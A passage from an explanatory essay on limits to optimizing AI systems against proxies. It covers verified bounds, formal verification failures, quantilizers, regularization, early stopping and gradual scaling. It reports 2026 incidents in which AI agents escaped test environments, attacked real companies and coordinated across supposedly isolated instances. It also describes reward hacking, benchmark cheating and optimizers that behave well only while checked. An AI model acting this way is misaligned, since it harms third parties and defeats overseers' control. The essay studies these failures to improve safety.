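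Most of the strategies were familiar. Criminals already publish malicious packages and use stolen passwords, and attacking the wrong company because of its name is an ordinary mistake. Anthropic judged that its incidents were more severe than earlier ones but did not amount to a new kind of misalignment. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, so those particular actions were new. But hackers routinely look for unknown flaws, and the benchmark was meant to measure skill at exploiting flaws.

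The cooperation is the behavior most likely to be new. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and took risks for the group, even though they were supposed to be isolated. But there were precedents inside OpenAI, where agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. One team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was.

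The incidents therefore give Carlier and Davidson's argument only partial support. The overseers did not know all the actions open to their agents, and serious harm followed. But a security expert could have listed nearly every type of action beforehand, so the overseers' unawareness was closer to the ordinary kind Hanson had in mind than to the kind that results from a vast gap in intelligence. Such a list would have been of limited use, because to prevent the attacks the testers needed to know which familiar tricks would work in their own systems, and the agents searched those systems more thoroughly than the testers had.

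## What a verified bound would and would not prevent

One proposed way to contain AI agents is to let them optimize freely within a *verified bound*, a limit proved or certified to hold under stated assumptions. A sound proof can rule out a particular harm however hard the agents search. But it covers only the effects that its assumptions describe, and other harms can keep growing while the agents stay within the bound.

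### How guaranteed safe AI would work

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of designs with three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes. It produces a certificate that other people can check.

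*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a busy warehouse. The world model would cover the building's layout and the movements of people and machines. The specification would forbid collisions. The robot's planner could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the robot would act only on plans the verifier had approved.

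The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification, whatever inputs it receives. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Designers rarely know exactly how the world works, so the model can be a set *M* of possible worlds, and the guarantee then has to hold in all of them. If *π* is the system's rule for choosing actions and *δ* is the highest acceptable risk, the guarantee has this form:

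P(π violates the specification in m) ≤ δ, for every m in M

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation. The verifier can establish that the inequality holds, but not that the real world is one of the worlds in *M*.

### Modelling every relevant effect

The definition of guaranteed safe AI addresses the problem of omitted variables. The world model should cover every potential future effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err toward overestimating those effects.

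In the warehouse, for instance, the designers could assume that a worker might move up to two metres in any direction in the next second, and the verifier would reject any plan that brought the robot within that distance. The robot would be slower than necessary, but the guarantee would not depend on predicting where the worker will walk.

Overestimation protects against misjudging the size of a known effect. It doesn't help when the model omits the effect, because there is nothing to overestimate. Stuart Russell's hypothetical catalyst for the oceans suffocates everyone through a reaction that uses up oxygen. A verifier could approve the catalyst if the model left out that reaction. Even with a perfect model of the chemistry, it could approve the catalyst if nobody had thought to include breathable air in the specification.

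The requirement to model every relevant effect addresses reactions missing from the model but not gaps in the specification, because an effect counts as relevant only if it bears on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law applies to specifications too, so a specification may need to be highly accurate when a system is good at planning.

They also discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. One reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a plan that is safe in the model has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability of being safe in reality. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

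The formula works only if *ε* covers the steps the system actually takes, and an optimizer may prefer the steps where the model is worst. Delgrange's robot learns mostly in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut that looks very efficient. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier track how reliable each part of the model is and treat such a route as uncertified. This should work when the system can recognize that a route is unfamiliar.

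Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. That may be true, but the system's auditors might not have such a model. An agent can also do harm with an inaccurate one. Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems partly because they had misjudged their situation, although the damage was nowhere near a threat to humanity.

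The best reply from proponents of verified bounds is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. The weak point is the assumption that the list of effects is complete, because writing it down does not make it much easier to check.

### An illustration with three features

The original example below uses invented numbers and adds a third feature to Neth's example of happiness and beauty. It shows what happens when a proof covers one omitted variable but not another.

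People care about *x*, *y* and *z*, and true value is x + y + z. The proxy is *x* alone. The three features compete for resources, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 24. The world starts at (3, 3, 3), which uses the whole budget and has a true value of 9. The designers have proved that the system cannot push *y* below 3. They have not modelled *z*, which no known action can take below zero.

| Situation | *x* (proxy) | *y* | *z* | True value |
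|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| *z* lowered to 2 | 3.58 | 3 | 2 | 8.58 |
| *z* lowered to 1 | 3.81 | 3 | 1 | 7.81 |
| *z* lowered to 0 | 3.91 | 3 | 0 | 6.91 |
| New action takes *z* to −3 | 3.99 | 3 | −3 | 3.99 |
| No floor on *y*, *z* at 0 | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |
| No floor on *y*, new action | 4.52 | 0 | −3 | 1.52 |

The floor preserves about 2.5 units of true value whether or not the system discovers the new action. But even with the floor in place, harm grows as the system optimizes the proxy harder, and the verifier would correctly report at every stage that *y* is at least 3.

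An observer could not tell from earlier data how bad the new action is. Between the start and *z* = 0, true value falls by 0.7 units for each unit of proxy gained at first, then by 3.5, then by 9. At the latest rate, gaining another 0.08 of proxy should reduce true value by about 0.7. The new action gains 0.08 and reduces true value by 2.9. Even an observer who had measured *z* perfectly throughout would have no observations of it below zero.

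A floor can also shift the harm to another feature. Lowering *z* from 3 to 0 gains the system 0.91 of proxy when the floor protects *y*, but only 0.55 when the system has already reduced *y* to 0. Suppose the system also loses the equivalent of 0.7 of proxy if it lowers *z* by any amount, for example because it risks getting caught. It would then reduce *y* to 0 and leave *z* alone if there were no floor, but reduce *z* to 0 if there were one. True value is 6.91 either way, so the floor has only moved the harm from a feature people were watching to one they weren't. Something similar may have happened in English hospitals when official waits fell and patients spent longer in tests before joining the list.

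Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Whether this would work here depends on how the designers modelled the budget. At the start, *x* and *y* together use 16 units of it. If the designers assumed a total budget of 16, then *x* could not exceed 3 while *y* stayed at 3, and a reading of 3.58 would expose the mistake at once. Overestimating what a system might do makes the proof safer but can make the monitor less sensitive. If the designers had allowed for a budget of 24, *x* could rise to 4 without contradicting the model, and the monitor would miss even the last step.

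All this assumes that *z* competes with *x*. If the two rose together, leaving *z* out of the model would do little harm.

### From gatekeepers to verified software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

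ARIA (2025) cancelled plans for a team to develop machine-learning capabilities for the programme, because it expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It later put Nora Ammann in charge and shifted the programme towards applications. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

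ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Power grids and medical devices remain possible later applications. On the programme's page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents.

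The original aim required a model of whatever part of the world a powerful AI might affect. The effects of software are much easier to list, so the new focus on software avoids some of the hardest modelling problems, at least for now. It also suits what AI can already do. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when it attempts a proof, because a small, well-tested program checks every step and rejects anything invalid.

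A proof checker is therefore an unusually good proxy. An AI that searches harder for something the checker will accept nearly always has to find a valid proof, whereas one that searches harder for an answer a reward model will score highly may find a worse answer. The weak point is then the statement the AI is asked to prove. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that verifies software, also think that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

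### What proofs about software have missed

Software is a good place to test these worries because engineers have been proving programs correct for years, and others have then looked for bugs in them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. Some of the bugs could crash servers or give users wrong answers.

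| Location of the bugs | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not rule out carrying out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible software libraries, the tools could approve an incorrect program |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The code assumed that messages never get lost or repeated, on a network where both can happen |

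The verified part of each system was a *protocol*, the procedure its computers use to agree on the data. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, searched specifically for errors in the protocols and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors. The proofs had worked, and all 16 bugs the study did find were in things that were assumed correct in the proofs.

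Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. But the kind of omission is informative because the developers' model left out something every network engineer knows, that messages can get lost or arrive twice. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly failed to foresee that agents could use familiar hacking techniques in their systems. The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testing them separately was practical, and the researchers built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

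A test from April 2026 is closer to the situation of an AI optimizer inside a verified bound, because an AI agent searched for the flaws. Other agents had written and verified a version of zlib, a common data compression tool, in the programming language Lean. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation so that the attacking agent would not know the code was verified. The agent then ran the code 105 million times in about 19 hours on inputs meant to break it.

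The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it. One was in the part that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could specify a size of several exabytes for its contents, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the software that every Lean program depends on to run. All proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct.

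Even a theorem with no such bugs beneath it can leave out most of what people want. One of the main theorems about this version of zlib is that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original file. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy it. The developers proved other properties, but an AI rewarded only for proving this one could earn the reward without writing a program that makes files smaller.

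The largest recent effort built its specifications from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the startup Theorem. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude used these tests to state and prove theorems that no input up to a fixed size causes a crash.

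EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and while writing them Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

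These results are substantial, but they apply only to programs modelled as running in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of the Linux operating system. The theorems also allow a library to exit normally and return a wrong answer, unless one of the existing checks would catch it. This matters when an AI may change the code as well as prove things about it, because a patch that made a library reject every input would also stop the crashes. Somebody still has to check that each patch leaves the library useful.

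Engineers can reduce the room for undetected errors by proving more of the assumptions that a proof relies on. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented the first published proof of the complete behavior of a Linux program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model than RISC-V and much more widely used. Proofs about the instructions a processor executes also remove the need to trust the compiler, the software that translates code into those instructions.

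The word "verified" can still make people overconfident, as Europe's certified emissions values did. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system whose developers had announced a project to verify all its core components. The proofs established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, which makes verified cryptographic software. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, and Cryspen published a long reply. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but complains that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified.

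### Narrow tasks with a closed set of effects

Verified bounds are most convincing for narrow tasks where the designers can list every effect that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside an approved area or after a set time. In each case, people build the device that the proof describes and can define the forbidden outcome exactly.

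For tasks like these, a proof, unlike audits and tests, doesn't get weaker as search power grows. Auditors and testers examine a sample of cases, so a system that searches more widely may find a case they missed. At the speed of the attack on zlib, trying every possible eight-byte file would take about 380 million years. A proof covers every file, so if the proof and its assumptions are correct, there is no flaw of the kind it rules out for an attacker to find, however capable the attacker is.

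As practical evidence, Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of the components was seL4, the core of an operating system. But the assumptions behind verification can still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

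The DNA synthesizer shows how far a closed set of effects extends. To prove that the machine never makes a sequence on a list, the designers need only the list and a model of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harmful applications stays below a limit for any sequence. That would require a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The simpler proof would not stop an AI that could design new pathogens, because the AI would not need one on the list. It would still be very valuable because it would stop people from ordering the known ones.

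With AI agents, the closest equivalent is to prove limits on what an agent can reach, rather than that everything it does will turn out well. A proof that a closed environment cannot send data to the internet involves fairly few effects. Such a proof might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got out by combining unknown software flaws that verified software might not have had. The proof would also have had to cover the shared software service through which the agents communicated.

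Such a proof would probably not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, which depended on a configuration error. A proof about the intended configuration could have been valid, and the models would still have reached the internet. Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the code between a verified program and its network. To prevent it, someone would have had to check that the real system matched the one described in the proof.

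## Ways to limit optimization inside a verified bound

A proof that protects one thing people care about leaves an optimizer free to damage whatever the designers did not model. Designers can restrict the search, keep the system near behavior they already trust, or check for damage and correct the target. These remedies have reduced harm in tests, but most need information that is hard to get when the harmful action is new.

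### Choosing at random among good actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper. It starts with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a competent person is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the highest-ranked fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random in proportion to its original probability. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what the person might do.

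MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI system told to cure cancer. An ordinary optimizer might reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. A quantilizer is much less likely to do this, because people rarely attempt it.

Discarding all but the best fraction *q* makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 10⁻⁶ per decision, on a scale where 1 is a catastrophe. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times as large, or 10⁻⁴. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%.

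Unlike a safety proof based on a world model, this bound covers harms that nobody has listed. Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee if designers know only that the trusted distribution's expected harm is below some level.

A quantilizer whose trusted distribution is human behavior cannot do anything that no person would ever do. An action that one person in 10,000 would take can make up at most 1% of a 0.01-quantilizer's choices. The system therefore stays closer to the range of behavior seen in human-run programmes, so the record of those programmes is better evidence about the system.

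### What a quantilizer gives up

The same limit applies to good ideas. If only one person in a million would think of the best strategy, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions. That rules out much of what people want a powerful optimizer for. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method is most useful when some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that otherwise copying people is better.

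A quantilizer also offers little protection against harms that are already common. In England, a third of ambulance trusts "corrected" their response times. If this raises the score, the top tenth of trusts might all be doing it, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that learned from the trusts might do it every time. A quantilizer that learned from Colombian officers and ranked actions by reported kills would have favoured murder.

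Repeated use also weakens the bound. At an expected harm of 10⁻⁴ per decision, 10,000 decisions could bring an expected total of one catastrophe. The problem is worse when a harm takes several steps. Suppose a harm takes three steps, and a person would take each one independently with a probability of one in 1,000. That person would take all three once in a billion attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take each with a probability of one in ten, and all three once in 1,000 attempts. The designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose among whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution of such plans.

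A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of what people would do can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it was. If a verifier first rejects 99% of what people would do and the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of the rest, an approved action can become 10,000 times as likely. This is fine if the rejected actions were the harmful ones, but a stricter verifier weakens the guarantee against harms it cannot detect.

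The designers must also know how harmful the trusted distribution is. To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, they would need about three million observed decisions without a catastrophe. When they estimate the harm, they can't subtract hidden benefits from hidden harms, as Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose half of people's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half have an unmeasured harm of 1,000. The average is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will cause a harm of 1,000 every time.

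Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, using human play as the trusted distribution. In one, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, though the true goal was to travel without falling over. An ordinary learning agent leaned forward and fell. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than that agent and better than an agent that copied all the human play. In the other two games, quantilizers beat the ordinary agent but did slightly worse than copying. The theoretical guarantee applied only in one of those two games, so it was a poor guide to where quantilizers would do better than copying.

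A quantilizer might also hand its task to an unrestricted optimizer. MIRI replied that the trusted distribution can make this delegation very unlikely. Such a distribution was easier to arrange in 2015 than now, when people routinely delegate work to AI agents.

### Searching less when the verifier is wrong

Best-of-*n* sampling works much like a quantilizer. An action can be chosen only if it is among the *n* samples, so it is at most *n* times as likely to be chosen as it would be with a single sample. Limiting *n* therefore limits the harm in the same way.

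*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm. The arm's control system proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator predicted the result of each, scored it for safety and progress, and selected the best. In some runs, the researchers added errors to the second simulator so that it was wrong about where objects were or how strongly the arm would respond.

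When the predictions were accurate, going from one candidate to 75 cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With faulty predictions, the share fell only to 9.1% on average over the 60 tasks, and in some groups of tasks more search increased violations. On the hardest tasks involving simulated people, with an arm that responded more weakly than predicted, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. The researchers picked out these groups because they showed the effect, and each rate is based on only 50 attempts.

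A stricter rule, whose result is the most relevant to verified bounds, allowed only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The arm still did something unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The wider search found more movements that looked safe and scored well because the prediction was wrong, and no filter based on the same predictions could have removed them.

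Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing randomly among the 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. When the arm's predicted response was wrong, the best setting for each kind of error reduced violations by about 2.5 percentage points and raised safe task completion by about four. The gains were smaller when the simulator's positions were wrong, and no single setting was best in every case. Each setting was tested in 600 attempts, so part of the improvement could be due to chance.

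### Stopping before the proxy fails

*Early stopping* means ending the optimization before it does more harm than good. Designers can do this without measuring the true goal during the run if they know how much it could differ from the proxy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule from this idea in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. The proxy and the true goal each increase fastest in a particular direction, and *θ* is the angle between those directions. If *θ* is zero, the proxy and the true goal rank all policies identically.

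At first the optimizer can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also improves the true goal if *θ*, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true goal's, is below 90°. Eventually it reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to turn and move along it, gaining less proxy per unit of distance. If its new direction is at an angle *φ* to the proxy's, its angle to the true goal's direction could be as large as *φ* + *θ*. Once that sum exceeds 90°, the true goal may be getting worse.

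The optimizer should therefore stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin *θ* times its highest possible rate. This threshold is half the highest rate if *θ* is 30° and about 17% of it if *θ* is 10°, so the optimizer can continue longer when *θ* is smaller.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in thousands of small artificial worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule has to prevent the fall for every true goal within the angle *θ*, so it often stops optimization when continuing would have raised the true reward. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the world.

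The guarantee holds only if *θ* is at least as large as the real angle. If the designers underestimate it, the optimizer can do as much harm as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating *θ* from expert judgements or from the data used to train a reward model. Neither would reveal an omitted variable that the experts and the data also leave out. The rule is also harder to apply to large systems, because it requires an estimate of how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

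### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Regularization* lets the optimizer continue but penalizes it for moving away from a trusted policy. Developers of language models already do this, usually by penalizing KL divergence. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out when such a penalty guarantees an improvement in the true goal.

They start with a proxy that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Let *P* be the gain in average proxy reward over the trusted policy, and *T* the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Then:

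T ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved. It is one less than the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times as likely each situation and action has become. For a one-off choice by a quantilizer, it is 1/*q* − 1.

The table below applies the formula to a quantilizer, assuming that the proxy scores follow a bell curve and that r = 0.9.

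| Fraction kept (*q*) | Gain in proxy (*P*) | Penalty for distance | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | +0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.87 | +0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.31 | +0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.90 | +0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.34 | −1.86 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee stops being useful somewhere between the top 5% and the top 1%. The true reward wouldn't necessarily fall at that point, because the formula assumes the worst errors consistent with the correlation. That assumption is appropriate if an optimizer may be searching for such errors. If the true reward also followed a bell curve and the proxy's errors were ordinary random ones, choosing from the top 1% would raise the true reward by 2.4 standard deviations.

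The result assumes that the new policy never does anything the trusted policy would never do. The designers also need to know the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, so they must have measured the true reward for a good sample of trusted behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that higher speeds normally go with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a good proxy for traffic flow. The correlation broke down when cars learned to block the slip road, which human drivers rarely do.

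What the penalty compares also matters. The usual penalty for language models compares the actions that the new policy and the trusted one would take in the same situation. In a diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the trusted one by this measure, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalize differences in the situations the two policies reach.

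The method worked well in the traffic simulation. Optimizing average speed without a penalty made the true reward about 25 times worse than under the trusted policy, which imitated human drivers. Training with the best penalty achieved 84% of the improvement over the trusted policy that came from training directly on the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the corresponding improvement. In both simulations, the best penalty was the one whose strength gave the highest true reward, and developers could not identify that strength without measuring the true reward.

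Another approach is *pessimism*, which lowers the scores of answers about which a reward model is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes this to discourage the optimizer from exploiting unfamiliar answers. It works only if the designers have a measure of uncertainty that recognizes those answers. Pessimism can miss errors, as Khattar's faulty simulator shows, because a prediction can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty.

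### Auditing outcomes and revising the specification

Designers can also accept that the specification is incomplete and correct it after measuring what happens in the world. The measurements have to come from outside the model the safety proof relies on, or they will have the same gaps as the model. In England, a survey of patients cast doubt on the hospitals' own figures for A&E waits. In Europe, drivers' fuel records revealed a difference between car emissions in the test and on the road, and a new test greatly reduced it.

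Revising the proxy has some theoretical support. Neth describes a result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy changes over time to cover whichever features currently matter most and least per unit of resources. If everything else stays constant, the optimizer reaches the best possible state. But someone would have to measure every feature and work out how much it matters at every stage, and Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't do this.

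Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a more realistic version. They trained a language model against a reward model, collected new judgements on its answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the process for four rounds. A larger reward model stood in for human judges. Over-optimization became less severe with each round, especially when they kept the judgements from earlier rounds. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four with every method they tested.

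Restarting the language model from its original version each round was reliable, but versions that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Correcting a specification may therefore not be enough if the system has already learned to exploit the old one. The experiment also favoured revision, because the language model was small, its underlying ability did not grow between rounds, and the judge was always available.

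Whether revision can keep pace depends on how quickly the optimizer finds loopholes and how quickly people close them. If a system finds two loopholes a month and each stays open for three months, six will be open at a time on average. A stronger system that finds 20 a month will have 60 open if repairs take just as long. European regulators took years to revise the car test, which was tolerable because carmakers redesign their models only every few years. OpenAI's agents took four hours to find a way to get the answer to any task in their benchmark.

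According to *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), Anthropic reported that reward hacks and loopholes in its training tasks had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. One response is to slow down the optimizer, which would give people time to make repairs. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* offers hearsay that Anthropic did this, quoting someone in contact with the data industry who had heard that the company paused purchases of training data from outside vendors and some reinforcement learning.

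It is also safer to keep some audit measures out of training and use them only to decide whether to continue. Deng and colleagues note that if developers put a detector for cheating into the training reward, the model may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. Once an audit measure becomes part of the target, it is another proxy subject to Campbell's law.

Closing a loophole can reveal how much of an apparent success was real. NIST, a US standards agency, reports that the company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. This works when people can rerun the test, but an audit comes too late if the first use of a loophole does irreversible damage, as with Russell's hypothetical catalyst.

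### Raising intensity in steps

A cautious developer could increase search power a little at a time and check for harm at each step. Neth calls a similar proposal "chill optimization". People optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. They only need to tell whether things are getting better or worse by the true goal, not measure it exactly. Even that can be difficult, because harm may be delayed, and things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimizer.

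Limiting optimization works best when harm grows gradually. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as best-of-*n* selection gets stronger. A developer who sees it rise and then fall can therefore stop, because it won't rise again. The paper's method for finding the peak needs a sample of answers with known true rewards. The theorem also assumes that the underlying model stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to replacing the model with a more capable one.

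This procedure fails when the system suddenly switches strategy. If harm grows smoothly, smaller steps limit the damage because each adds only a little harm before the next check. In a sudden switch, or phase transition, all the harm arrives at once, however small the step that triggers it. Earlier checks can't detect the harmful strategy because the system has not yet used it. In the traffic experiment, for example, the behaviour of the small networks gave no sign that larger ones would block the slip road.

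Choosing the best of *n* random samples gives more warning than using an optimizer that reliably finds the highest-scoring action available. Suppose a harmful action gets the highest proxy score but has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample. Best-of-*n* will choose it in 0.1% of decisions when *n* is 1,000, 1% when *n* is 10,000, 10% when *n* is 100,000 and 63% when *n* is a million. Auditors who examined several hundred decisions at each value of *n* would probably see it at 10,000, before it became common. The reliable optimizer would give no such warning, because it would switch to the harmful action as soon as that action became available.

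An optimizer might also behave well during the checks because it recognizes them as checks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that adversarial proxy failure is especially hard to observe at low levels of optimization, both because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over and because an adversary that arises from the system's own optimization won't appear until that optimization is powerful enough.

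Recent experiments suggest watching for signs that come before the harm. Beigi and colleagues, for example, asked their models questions about flawed tests, and the scores roughly indicated how soon sustained cheating would begin. When a model scored about 0.15 out of 1, sustained cheating was more than 60 training steps away, and at 0.55 it was about 20 steps away. A developer who checked every ten steps would have had time to stop training. But the researchers had to know about the flaw to ask the models about it.

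Deng and colleagues tried to predict the onset of cheating before training begins. They defined onset as the first training step at which a model cheats in at least half of its attempts. A model's initial rate of cheating was a poor predictor, because some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach onset. They therefore built a simulator that learns from a few training runs how success at cheating on one problem spreads to others.

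The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion, under eight different training plans. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five real runs of each plan to predict the others, the error was 23.5%. When they used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, cheating took almost twice as long to become dominant.

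Their results also complicate the idea of building up gradually. Training on easy problems first made cheating start sooner than many other problem orders did, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, when honest solutions were too rare to compete with cheating. Allowing more attempts per problem, a form of search power, could also make cheating start sooner. The simulator can forecast these effects only for kinds of cheating that appear in its reference runs, and in these experiments the researchers had planted both loopholes themselves.

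Since some switches will come without warning, developers can also limit the damage from the first one. They can try each increase in search power on a few reversible tasks before using it widely, and keep the previous version ready to take over. A trial on a single junction would have shown the problem with the blocked slip road. Trials help less if the environment is less closed than the developers believe, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026.
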